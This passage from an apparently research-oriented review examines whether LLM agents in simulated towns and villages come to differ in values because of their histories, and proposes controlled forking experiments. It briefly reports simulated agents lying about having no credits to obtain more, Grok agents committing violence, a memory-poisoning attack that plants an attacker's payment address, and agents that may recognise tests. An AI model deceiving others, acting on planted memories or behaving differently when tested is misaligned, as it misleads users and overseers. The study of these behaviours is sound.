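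Akkil and colleagues treat this as "normative drift", in which an agent adopts the norms of those around it. Three violations are too few to establish that. If Kade had broken rules at the same average rate in the Claude town, the chance of seeing none in 1,826 actions would still have been about 26%. All three violations were aimed at the agent who had burned down Kade's home, which suggests a reaction to that agent rather than a general change in Kade's norms. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived through the same fires and never broke a rule in more than 4,000 actions.

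The evidence from Grok is statistically much stronger. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another and in 0.4% in the mixed town. The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed 10 violations, compared with about 105 expected at the higher rate. Those three had only three of the ten roles, which could explain some of the difference. But Blackbox threw the first recorded punch in the Grok town, and the agent with that role in the mixed town committed nine violations in all. Living with different agents evidently changed how often Grok agents resorted to violence. Their values may have stayed the same, because an agent surrounded by others who punch has more reasons to punch back.

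For the other single-model towns, the most important figures, those for individual residents, are mostly missing. The 683 crimes in the Gemini town could be the work of two residents or of all ten, and only the second would suggest that the model behaves uniformly. The paper gives a rate for only one role in any single-model town, which is 3.6% for Kade when played by Grok. The paper announces the release of logs that would let anyone work out the rest, but an undated copy of Akkil and colleagues' project page lists the tool-call data as coming soon.

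Even in the peaceful Claude town, residents may have differed in ways that crime counts do not measure. Some announced that they had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent them one, although the town's ledger showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues verified 18 such deceptions, more than in any other town, and set aside another 11 false statements that residents had spread as part of declared experiments. They counted each lie once per recipient, so all 29 came from only about six episodes. They do not report which residents lied. If two or three were responsible and the others stayed honest when equally short of credits, that would be a promising sign of a value difference.

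### Running the same cast again

Two later projects repeated their simulations with the same characters, so that one persona on one model went through several different histories.

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a dry landscape where each had to find water to survive. The agents' personas ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent had a fixed description of its original values and moral boundaries, and a copy that it could rewrite when it reflected on its memories. The main study consisted of nine runs of up to 300 rounds, three at each of three levels of water loss.

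The agents added 111 moral boundaries to their descriptions. The largest group, with 27, concerned self-deception and included "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The history of a single persona could vary widely between runs. An agent called Hale revised its description five times in one run and eventually called itself capable of self-deception, but in six others it died before reflecting at all.

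Here the agents were at least writing about values, but Ng and colleagues caution that a revised description does not show that the model has acquired a lasting value or that its actions have changed. Several features of the design could produce revisions without any change in values. When the agents reflected, the software showed them their old and current descriptions side by side, which may have implied that they should have changed. A setting also controlled how often they reflected. In a separate test of 40 rounds, five of the 25 agents revised their descriptions at the most sensitive setting and one did at the least sensitive. When a ruthless character resolves to protect others, it may be learning from the drought or drifting back towards Claude's default character. Ng and colleagues note that they would need agents without personas to tell which.

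An assigned persona is an unreliable baseline. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that in nearly half of cases, agents failed from the outset to show the values they were assigned. A mismatch between an agent's persona and its later behaviour therefore does not prove that experience changed the agent, unless researchers also measured its behaviour on the first day.

Alisch and colleagues, whose memory swaps were described earlier, did more repeat runs. They ran the same world ten times with the same 50 personas and one model, for a total of 700 hours. The agents had no goals and communicated through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. In every world, contact between agents surged early, then narrowed to a few lasting pairs.

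Pairs of agents that became friends in at least five of the ten worlds were 2.7 times as common as expected, even after allowing for how sociable each agent was. This suggests that the agents' starting characters made some friendships likely before the run began, though the finding held only for one combination of model and personas. Some differences between two agents at the end of a single run may therefore come from how they started rather than from what happened during it.

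### Why these runs do not test values

In the table, "not compared" means that agents faced such choices but the researchers did not compare them on the same one.

| Run | Style | Habits | Relationships | Values | Costly choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takata and colleagues | Messages, hashtags | Movement | Who met whom | Not measured | None in the world |
| *OpenLife* | Subjects of writing | Spontaneous activity | Who addressed whom | Not measured | Not compared |
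| *Emergence World* | Public writing | Crimes, votes | Declared ties | Not measured | Not compared |
| *MicroVerse* | Self-descriptions | Recorded actions | Recorded in memory | Stated boundaries only | Not compared |
| Alisch and colleagues | Expressed traits and emotions | Platform use | Lasting pairs | Personality tests | None required |

The gap in the last two columns results from the freedom that makes these simulations attractive. Agents choose where to go and whom to deal with, so no two of them face the same decision. A resident who never steals may care about property or may never have run short of credits. One who burns down a library may care little for the public or may be taking revenge on someone inside. The definition of a value difference requires the facts and relationships to be the same for both agents, but in an open world these diverge from the first day.

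The consequences of an action vary in the same way. Theft in *Emergence World* could lose an agent friends and reputation, but for an agent close to death it was also a way to survive, and honesty then put its survival at risk. To compare two residents' honesty, we would need to know how much energy each had left when it decided whether to lie. Total counts of crimes or lies don't separate desperate acts from casual ones.

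The logs may already contain some of the missing evidence. Residents of *Emergence World* could store their core beliefs and fundamental values in a part of memory called the soul, which the software included in their instructions at every turn. Akkil and colleagues describe each town with eleven indicators, none of which uses these entries. Comparing what the ten Claude residents wrote there would show whether they had come to state different values, though not whether they would act on them.

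None of the five projects bases its findings on a moral dilemma put to every agent at the end. Alisch and colleagues came closest. They froze a copy of each agent at eleven points in every run and gave the copies personality tests outside the world, where their answers could not affect what happened next. With ten worlds, the same procedure could have put the case of Tomas and Ilse to ten versions of one persona, each with a different past and no stake in the outcome.

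## Giving agents different histories under controlled conditions

To find out what a particular experience does to an agent, an experimenter can copy one agent and choose what happens to each copy:

1. Run Nora in her village for ten days, so that she has a trade, neighbours and some ordinary memories.
2. Save the complete state of the village and copy it.
3. Toss a coin to decide in which copy Ben cheats Nora and in which he helps her.
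4. Let both villages run for another two weeks.
5. Freeze each Nora by storing her memory, persona and recent conversation.
6. Load a fresh copy of the frozen agent for every probe, record the answer and delete the copy.

Copying a village is mostly a matter of keeping complete records. *WhatIf* (2026), a tool for trying out policies on simulated populations, saves every agent's position, decisions, messages and past prompts after each round. To fork a run, it copies the saved rounds up to the chosen point into a new record and continues from there. The whole village has to be copied because, if only Nora were, both Noras would share the same neighbours, and the one who was helped would soon hear about the timber.

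The coin toss is useful even though the two Noras are identical at the fork, because conditions can change between runs. If the cheated village always ran first and the provider updated the model before the second run, the effect of the update would look like an effect of the betrayal. With many forks and a separate toss for each, such differences tend to even out. A provider can change a commercial model without changing its name, which is partly why Alisch and colleagues ran their main worlds on their own hardware.

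A well-behaved model playing Ben may refuse to cheat anyone, so the experimenter has to script his part. The rotten timber also costs Nora money. If she later refuses to give up three days' wages, she may be doing so only because she is poorer than her other copy, so both copies need the same savings before the probes begin.

Deleting each copy after one probe keeps the probes from influencing one another. Otherwise, a question about Ben would enter Nora's memory as a new event. In Park and colleagues' design, the question would also make the betrayal easier to retrieve for the next question, because the software measures a memory's age from when it was last retrieved. Alisch and colleagues avoided both problems by using frozen copies.

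### How an old event reaches a new decision

Nora's memories compete for limited space in the model's input. Park and colleagues' software gives each one a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since it was last retrieved, so after two weeks without retrieval the score is about 19% of its original value (0.995³³⁶). The model rates an event's importance from 1 to 10 when the software first stores it. For example, it gave tidying a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the memory and the present situation. The software rescales each score so that the lowest value in memory becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, adds the three with equal weight, and gives the model the top-scoring memories that fit in its prompt.

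Two weeks after the fork, the council asks the cheated Nora to judge between Tomas and Ilse. Two of her memories might score as follows:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben sold me rotten timber and kept the money | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| I counted the grain sacks in the common store this morning | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

If there is room for only one memory, the model judges Tomas using a count of sacks and nothing about Ben. Rating the betrayal as the most important event of Nora's life would raise its score only to 1.3. To outrank the sack count, it would need a relevance above 0.7, which is unlikely for a timber fraud when the question is about grain. Transfer probes make this problem worse because they differ from the agent's history, so the key event is hard to retrieve.

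The event can still influence the agent through a reflection. If the cheated Nora wrote yesterday that she has stopped letting people off their debts, that note might score 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.1, higher than both memories in the table. Park and colleagues' software stores each reflection with pointers to the records it is based on, so an experimenter can trace the note back to Ben.

Self-written identity notes, like the identity files in *OpenLife*, avoid this competition because the software always includes them. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, every agent starts with the note "I am a neutral individual." The published pseudocode has the model rewrite the note from the 20 latest records, so Ben's fraud would have to affect the note before 20 newer records displaced it.

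If the two forks judge Tomas alike, the betrayal may have left Nora's values unchanged, or it may never have reached the model. Park and colleagues list failure to retrieve relevant memories among their agents' most common errors. The experimenter can check for this by logging the full input for every probe and by asking another disposable copy what Ben did with the timber. The experimenter can also put the record of the betrayal directly into a further copy's input. If the forks differ only then, the earlier agreement came from a failure to retrieve the memory. If they still agree, it becomes much more plausible that the betrayal does not affect how Nora judges strangers.

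### Removing one memory at a time

Even when the betrayal appears in the input, it may not affect the verdict. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories before paying for a flight. One memory looks suspicious and scores high on both relevance and model attention, but it is harmless. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, and only changing that one prevents the theft. Relevance scores can therefore explain why a memory entered the input without showing whether it affected the action.

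To find which memory caused an action, Pan and colleagues restore the agent to the moment before it acted and run it twice with the same random seed. One run uses the original memories. In the other, a language model has rewritten a single memory to remove the suspected influence while keeping its harmless facts. They repeat each pair three times and take the majority result. They did this to train a detector for planted memories, but the same procedure would work for Nora, with "Ben sold me rotten timber and kept the money" rewritten as "Ben sold me timber".

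Three repeats may be enough to see whether a payment goes to a thief, but they are too few to compare forks when one reaches a verdict 70% of the time and the other 40%. Changing one memory at a time can also miss a cause that Nora has stored twice. If both the original record and a later reflection push her towards fairness, removing only one may change nothing, so each will look irrelevant. The experimenter should also remove the event together with every reflection and self-description derived from it.

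Removing the betrayal from Nora's frozen memory shows whether her present verdict depends on the record of it. Rerunning the two weeks without the betrayal also captures its later effects. Perhaps she stopped lending, lost two friends as a result and became harsher because of that. Her verdict might then stay the same after every mention of Ben is removed, even though none of this would have happened without him.

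### What each control rules out

| Condition | What the agent receives | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral history | Two ordinary weeks of equal length | Any additional text would have had the same effect |
| Swapped memories | The other fork's memory | Something outside memory caused the difference |
| Deleted event | Its own memory without Ben's conduct or anything derived from it | Other events in those weeks caused the difference |
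| Persona only | The starting description and an empty memory | The persona produces the verdict without any history |
| Repeated event | The same event in several new copies of the village | One unusual run produced the difference |

The best existing template for the neutral control comes from work on AI assistants. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories of a user's private life affect unrelated professional tasks. In one of their 105 scenarios, the user likes to skim novels, and the assistant has to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. The assistant faced each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories matched those showing a trait in structure, length and detail.

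Dabas and colleagues measured the share of critical settings for which the model made a worse choice with memories than without them. Across eight models, this share was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The neutral rate reflects both chance and the effect of having any memories at all. Without the neutral condition, they would have attributed the whole change to the user's traits.

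Stored text can evidently influence an agent's actions even when it is irrelevant to them. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate only from 0.50 to 0.33, while the rate with neutral memories was 0.07. In Llama 3.3 70B, the biased memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or thrifty. Pushing the activity back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

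Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as a memory about travelling "economy" and a setting with the same name. When the researchers replaced each scenario's memories with another scenario's, which showed the same trait but shared no terms, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. Nora's probes should therefore avoid timber, carpentry and any other distinctive words from her history with Ben.

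However, the planted preferences differ from a lived history in ways that matter for Nora. They belong to the user, so an assistant that picks the quick check may be trying to please someone it takes to be impatient, which would be an information effect. Each test was a single request, so the assistant never acted on these memories or dealt with the results. The researchers also refined every scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible. Their rates therefore measure how far memories can push a model in the worst case, and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary fortnight would cause drift.

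A dull fortnight may also be too weak a comparison for a betrayal. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 personas a personality questionnaire before and after telling them about a life event, such as a divorce or a promotion. In a check on eight models, scores moved by 0.10 to 0.24 points on a five-point scale after the event, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 when the personas retook the test without one. But in the main test of 11 models, traits that the event does not clearly change in people shifted about as often as traits that it does. Any dramatic event seems to change the answers, so a second control could have a storm destroy the same timber. Nora would lose as much, but nobody would have wronged her.

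### Swaps, personas and repeats

The two frozen Noras share a model and a persona, so swapping their memories should swap their verdicts. If the cheated Nora still favours fairness while holding the helped Nora's memory, something else must be the cause, perhaps recent conversation that the software stores separately. Alisch and colleagues swapped memory and conversation together inside a running world, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

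Swapping memories in a running village also changes how the neighbours behave. Alisch and colleagues exchanged the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. When the simulation continued without the swap, Leonard's closest contact, Mary, sent him 574 messages over a day. After the swap, she sent him none and sent 30 to Jacquelynn, who now had his memories. The swap therefore changed the agents' social contact as well as their memories. Swapping memories between frozen copies avoids this complication.

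An agent's memory also contains examples of its own conduct. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) examined what happens when one model takes over another model's task history. On a shopping task, the small Qwen3.5-4B scored roughly 35 points higher after inheriting the history of the much stronger Qwen3.5-27B. The paper describes such shifts as consistent with the transfer of behaviour but does not claim to have proved the cause. If the cheated Nora has refused three loans, her memory also holds three examples of refusing, and the model may continue the pattern without weighing the decision. An extra condition could keep what others did to her but remove her own responses.

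The persona-only condition, in which the agent has no memories, shows which history changed its choices. Suppose Nora favours fairness 70% of the time after being cheated and 40% of the time after Ben helps her. If she also favours fairness 70% of the time with no memories, the difference comes from Ben's help rather than the betrayal.

Repeating the event matters because the weeks after it can go many ways. In Alisch and colleagues' ten runs of one world, 544 pairs of agents formed a lasting tie at least once, but only 23 did so in four or more runs. One cheated Nora might befriend a forgiving priest and another a bitter shopkeeper. With only one village of each kind, the experimenter would attribute the shopkeeper's influence to Ben. Giving each frozen Nora the probe more times would not correct this error.

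### Failures and their signs

Storing an event as a summary can remove the sense that it was temporary. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave three models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida" to store as notes. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed the first form into the second, losing the hint that the job might be temporary. In no pair did it change only the second form into the first. One model reading the notes, GLM-5.2, then acted without checking with the user on 64% of "works" notes but only 40% of "is working" notes. Other models reading the notes showed a smaller difference, none, or the opposite. In Nora's memory, the same change would turn "Ben is cheating his customers" into "Ben cheats his customers", which makes possibly temporary behavior sound like a lasting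 trait.

The timing of the summaries also matters. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 stored lessons from correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when it summarised all 19 at once, but fell to 53% by the tenth round when it updated the lessons after each puzzle, even though the experiences were the same.

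This could bias a comparison between forks that use Park and colleagues' software. If the model rates the betrayal as more important than the help, the cheated Nora will reflect sooner, and the forks will differ in how often the model has rewritten their memories. Having both forks reflect on the same fixed schedule removes that difference. Keeping the original records alongside the summaries also helps, because summaries can lose the details of an event. The usual sign of this is a copy that remembers "difficulties with a supplier" but can't say what Ben did.

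The opposite failure is a memory that states the agent's values outright. If the input contains "I care more about fairness than mercy", the probe mostly tests whether the model follows a description of itself. Dabas and colleagues found that common memory systems often produce such sentences unprompted, because they drop the context of a preference and store it as a general rule. An experimenter can search the input for such a sentence and give it to a version of Nora that has only the persona. If she then judges Tomas exactly as the cheated fork does, the sentence is enough to explain the difference.

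A sentence stating the moral is effectively a persona if it comes from the experimenter's script. If Nora wrote it herself after the betrayal, it is a product of her history, but the experimenter should still remove it and repeat the probe to see whether the events alone have any effect.

Talking to each other may also make agents more alike. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) put five copies of one model with different starting opinions into group discussions. On average, the agents' susceptibility to the group was above 80%, though the models tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, are now old. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) found that single conversations between models vary widely and that a regular pattern of agreement appears only when many are combined. Nora's neighbours run on the same model as she does, and most have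 never been cheated, so two weeks of gossip could draw her back towards the model's default views.

If this is happening, the forks will differ most soon after the event and less each day after that. Testing copies frozen at several points would reveal the decline, and running a parallel pair of villages with little conversation would help show whether conversation caused it. With only a single test at the end, researchers would see two similar Noras and not know they had ever differed.

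A difference that is still growing at the last freeze suggests that the run was too short. Alisch and colleagues found that a pair's chance of staying in contact rose with each consecutive hour and levelled off near 90% after seven. A three-hour run would have shown acquaintances but no lasting friendships. One fraud may also be too little to change how Nora sees strangers, so some forks should be defrauded three times and others nine, by different people and over a longer period. If nine frauds don't change her verdict on Tomas even when all nine are in the model's context, a longer simulation is unlikely to change it.

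## Asking agents about values and moral dilemmas

Once an experimenter has frozen the two Noras, the quickest way to compare them is to ask both the same questions. Researchers use value questionnaires, in which an agent rates general statements, and moral dilemmas, in which it judges a particular conflict.

Psychologists often use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 scored items about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For one item, the agent rates from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant) how much "whether or not someone acted unfairly" matters when deciding whether something is right or wrong.

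*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead used 131 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The model rated each one from 1 (blame falls strongly on the post's author) to 5 (blame falls strongly on the others). The case of Tomas and Ilse is the same kind of dilemma.

A questionnaire covers many values quickly, and because its items mention nobody from the village, it also tests whether an agent's values carry over beyond the village. But an agent can rate every value highly. In a test of 15 models without personas, the average rating was 4.4 out of 5 for fairness and 4.1 for care.

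A dilemma makes the agent choose between two values. An agent's verdict in one dilemma about grain is weak evidence of how it would judge a broken promise, so an experimenter needs many dilemmas, each with clearly stated facts. Value questions and dilemmas both record what an agent says, which may differ from what it would do.

### Spread between characters and noise within them

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) tested 15 models in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They varied the model and the assigned persona but gave no agent a history. Each model answered every item ten times as each of 100 personas, for a total of 30,000 requests.

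For persona *p* and item *q*, let μ be the average of the ten ratings and σ their standard deviation. Costa and colleagues define two quantities:

Moral robustness: R = 1/σ̄, where σ̄ is the average of σ over all personas and items

Moral susceptibility: S = average over items of τ, where τ = √[(1/P) Σₚ (μₚ − μ̄)²]

P is the number of personas and μ̄ is the average of their ratings on the item. Susceptibility measures how far apart the personas' ratings are. With two personas, if one averages 4 on an item and the other averages 2, τ is 1. Robustness measures how consistently one persona answers when asked again, so it is the inverse of resampling noise.

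| Model | Average noise (σ̄) | Robustness (R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.009 | 107.7 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 10.0 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.22 | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.77 |

Comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Grok 4 shows why both quantities are needed. The differences between personas were about as large for both models, but Grok's repeated answers varied roughly 33 times as much. If a researcher asked two Grok personas a question once each, a difference in their ratings could easily be noise. Robustness alone would be just as misleading, because a model that ignored its persona and always answered 3 would be perfectly robust.

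Costa and colleagues argue that robustness comes mainly from post-training, because it differed sharply between developers and did not depend on model size. They attribute susceptibility to pre-training, because it was similar across developers. If they are right, the post-training that makes Claude so consistent has not stopped it from giving different characters different moral views, which counts somewhat against the case for shallow divergence. But one developer's models may share pre-training data as well as post-training methods, so differences between developers could come from either stage.

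A wide spread in answers can also be misleading. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave the same questionnaire to four models before and after fine-tuning them on insecure code, which makes models behave badly in general. Susceptibility rose by 70% on average and robustness fell by 75%. The personas' answers had become more extreme, with GPT-4o's share of 0s and 5s rising from 19% to 73%, but the personas had not acquired richer values. If two personas move from ratings of 2 and 3 to ratings of 0 and 5, the spread τ rises from 0.5 to 2.5, even though the same persona still gives the higher rating.

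That experiment changed the weights, but a history might also make an agent answer in extremes, so an experimenter should check how often each Nora uses the ends of the scale. To test whether the extreme ratings came from a failure to follow the answer format, Costa and Vicente gave GPT-4o a table that matched letters to numbers and asked it to look up a letter. Every version of the model got all 300 lookups right, which ruled out that cause. The same test would show whether a long memory has made either Nora worse at following the format.

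The two formulas also work when *p* stands for a history instead of a persona. Susceptibility then measures how much one agent's answers differ between histories, and robustness still measures the noise.

### How personas change a verdict

Liu and colleagues also varied personas, but tested them on dilemmas. They created 500 personas by combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and ran them on four models. The dilemmas were all disputes that had divided human judges, whose ratings averaged 3, the neutral midpoint.

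In GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, the average for every group of personas was below 3, meaning that they leaned towards blaming the author. The models also leaned this way without a persona. Authoritarian-right personas assigned the author the most blame and libertarian-left personas the least. The persona therefore changed the degree of blame more than its direction. The fourth model, Qwen3-235B, did not show this general tendency.

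An average over 131 disputes can hide reversals in individual cases, even if it looks as though a character can only adjust a single moral outlook. Liu and colleagues later staged debates between personas that had taken opposite sides in a dispute, so some personas must have reversed the verdict. An experimenter comparing the two Noras should count such reversals as well as compare averages.

Ideology and personality had the strongest effects, while social class had no significant effect on blame. A history may act more like social class than ideology, because it gives facts about a person's life rather than describing how they judge. A history that includes "Ben sold me rotten timber" might therefore change Nora's verdicts less than a persona that calls her unforgiving.

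In the debates, two agents argued for up to five rounds and rated the blame again after each turn. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often. As in Geng and colleagues' test of GPT-5, the final question was the one the agents had just debated, so a changed answer might not carry over to the next dispute.

### Values over repeated conversations

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury) combined personas with short histories. Its 1,238 agents were based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each agent received a biography, a communication style and a position on each of two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values.

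The agents held 3,895 conversations about topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. Each agent took part in about six, which averaged fewer than ten turns. A language model then judged which values each agent had expressed. Strict scoring required an agent to lean clearly towards its assigned side, while lenient scoring also accepted a balanced position.

| Model | Showed assigned values at first (strict) | Showed assigned values at first (lenient) | Drifted later (strict) | Drifted later (lenient) |
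|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

On the strict measure, more than half of the agents failed to show their assigned values in their first two conversations, whichever model they ran on. Only about 2 to 7% drifted from those values later. A persuasive communication style was the strongest predictor of early failure, raising the odds three- to fivefold. Atif and colleagues suspect that an agent told to persuade looks for whatever argument will work and neglects its assigned values.

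The agents' biographies also seem to have interfered with their assigned values. When the researchers removed all demographic details and gave 82 agents only their values, strict success rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. They chose those 82 to cover every combination of values evenly, unlike the full group, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable. Still, a model evidently makes inferences from a biography that can conflict with the values in the prompt.

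The design could easily have missed changes in an agent's values, so the low drift rates may not mean that experience rarely changes them. Six conversations are a short history, and nobody cheated or rescued anyone in them. The prompts also had each agent consider whether it wanted the other speaker to move towards its own position, which may have encouraged it to hold firm. The drift measure compared an agent's first two conversations with its whole record, which included those same two, so a third of a six-conversation record was being compared with itself.

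Agents may also simply follow a description of their values when their memory contains one. After each conversation, a model wrote a summary that included the estimated short-term and long-term effects on the agent's values, and later prompts contained these summaries. Leaving the estimates out for half of the agents would show how much they matter.

The judging was uncertain too. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so Atif and colleagues call their percentages approximate. The large gap between early failure and later drift is more trustworthy than a drift rate of 2%.

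Another study appears to have found much larger changes. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* cites *Beyond Preset Identities* by Zhang, Song and Wang (2026) for the claim that agents in simulated societies form stances that can override their assigned identities. The first version of *Beyond Preset Identities* did make this claim. It described a community of 30 GPT-4o agents debating a waste incinerator. Ten were environmental advocates, ten supported economic growth and ten were neutral. A researcher joined as a new resident and argued for one side, either calmly or emotionally. After calm environmental arguments, 90% of the neutral agents moved to the environmental side, while calm economic arguments had little effect.

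The current version no longer includes the claim that the agents' stances overrode their identities. Its main example is eight environmental agents that heard emotional economic appeals. They moved only from 7 to 6 on the stance scale and still put the environment first. Neutral agents drifted towards the environmental side even without social contact, so life in the community cannot explain that drift. The model's default character is a more likely cause, and it may also explain many of the early failures that Atif and colleagues found.

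A comparison of four models supports this reading. Llama 3.1 8B agents ended an average of 1.95 to 2.00 points from their assigned positions, whichever side the researcher took and whatever the tone. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents ended an average of 0.13 to 0.20 points away. Each figure comes from one run, but the choice of model clearly mattered much more than what the researcher said. Similarly, if both Noras and a third with a neutral history all become more merciful, the model they share explains the change better than anything Ben did.

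### Agents built from real lives

A person's life story gives a model far more information than a short persona does. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They then gave GPT-4o each full transcript and asked it to answer as that person. All the agents used the same model, so any differences between them came from the transcripts.

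In that early version, the agents matched 69% of their subjects' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When the subjects retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81% of their own earlier answers, so the agents were 85% as accurate as the subjects. Agents that received only demographic facts were 71% as accurate as the subjects. The subjects also played economic games for real money, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to share with another. The interviews did not significantly reduce the agents' error on these games.

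Later work was less encouraging at first. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors (2025)* was a large test of models that imitate real individuals. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those people's answers, and were modestly more accurate than those of the same model given no personal information.

Park, Zou and colleagues have since rerun their study with Claude Opus 5.5 and added each person's survey answers to the interviews, after removing questions that duplicated the test. Survey accuracy rose from 60.4% with demographic facts to 72.8% with the combined material, compared with 79.5% for people repeating their own answers. In the games, the agents' average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the combined material. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The combined material therefore improved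 predictions of what people said about themselves and their views, but not of how they shared money.

This is strong evidence that different life stories can make one model state different attitudes, but weaker evidence about values that develop from events, because people state many of their views in an interview. The transcripts contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Nora's memory of the timber, by contrast, contains an opinion about debt relief only if she wrote one there.

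When a model reduced each interview to a bulleted list of facts, the agents' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. The facts evidently mattered more than the person's way of speaking, so a good summary of Nora's fortnight might preserve most of its influence. The researchers also checked whether each agent resembled its subject more than it resembled the model with no personal information. Agents given only demographic facts agreed with that generic model 75% of the time and with their subjects 61% of the time. Agents given the combined material agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with their subjects 73% of the time. The persona-only control allows the same comparison for each Nora.

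### Writing the probes

A probe's wording can create a difference between the Noras or hide one. "Should Tomas repay the sack?" and "Should the village forgive Tomas's debt?" offer the same choice, so an agent that says yes to both is agreeing with whatever it is asked. Other versions can swap the names or mention Ilse's hunger before the child's illness. With six wordings and 20 fresh copies of each Nora per wording, the experimenter collects 240 replies. If the Noras differ on only one wording, a phrase in it probably caused the difference. Each request should contain one question, as in Costa and colleagues' test.

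The experimenter also has to choose a temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Costa and colleagues used 0.1, which makes answers very repeatable. When the answer is a single word, lowering the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/T. Suppose one Nora chooses mercy 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and the other chooses it 40% of the time. At 0.1, the first would choose it about 98% of the time and the second about 2%. This would make a modest difference look like near-total disagreement, so the probes should use the same temperature as the village simulation.

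**Forced choice or free text.** A forced choice between repayment and forgiveness is easy to count, but it rules out compromises such as repaying half the sack after the harvest. Free text allows compromises and shows how the agent understood the facts. But it is difficult to interpret, and Atif and colleagues' judge agreed only weakly with their annotators. A judge might also mistake the curt tone of a Nora who was cheated for severity. One solution is to take the verdict from one copy of the agent and a free answer from another, then have a judge read the free answers without knowing which history each agent had.

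The order of the rating and the reasons also matters. Costa and colleagues asked for the rating first, so the written reasons could not have influenced it. Asking for reasons first lets the agent bring up something from its past before it decides. If the Noras' ratings differ only when the reasons come first, their histories may affect the ratings through explicit reasoning.

Refusals need recording too. Costa and colleagues dropped a persona from a model's results if the model refused to rate even one item as that persona, because their formula needs a complete set of ratings. If the cheated Nora refuses to judge Tomas more often than the helped Nora does, dropping her refusals would remove part of the difference between them.

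**Unfamiliar dilemmas.** A model has probably read many discussions of famous dilemmas, so both Noras may repeat the usual answer. Disputes from a public forum carry a similar risk, because the training data may include the original posts and other users' verdicts. New cases avoid this, particularly if the experimenter varies them in steps. Tomas might owe one sack, then two, then five, while everything else stays the same. If one Nora forgives up to four sacks and the other only one, the experimenter learns how differently they weigh mercy, which a single case might not have shown.

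A request to rate abstract considerations from 0 to 5 is unlike anything else that happens in the village, so the agents may recognise it as a test. They may then answer in the model's default character, which would make the two Noras look more alike than they are. A question from the village council fits the setting better, and the experimenter can present the same case in both forms to see whether the verdicts change.

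The clearest sign that an agent has recognised a test is reasoning that mentions an evaluation or asks what a moral agent would do, as in the tractor experiment described earlier. Another is that both Noras give polished answers without their usual manner. The experimenter can also tell some copies that the question is a test. If their verdicts differ from those of the other copies, the others were probably not treating it as a test. If the verdicts are the same, either the others had already recognised the test or knowing about it makes no difference. Each Nora needs this check separately, because two weeks of being cheated may have made one of them quicker to suspect a trick.

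## Checking whether stated differences carry over into action

Suppose the cheated Nora says that Tomas should repay the sack of grain, and the helped Nora says that the village should forgive the debt. The council then gives each Nora the village ledger and asks her to settle the matter. If both cancel the debt, their histories have changed what they say about mercy but not what they do. Two Noras might also give the same answer but make different entries in the ledger. An experimenter who only asked questions would overstate the difference in the first case and miss it in the second.

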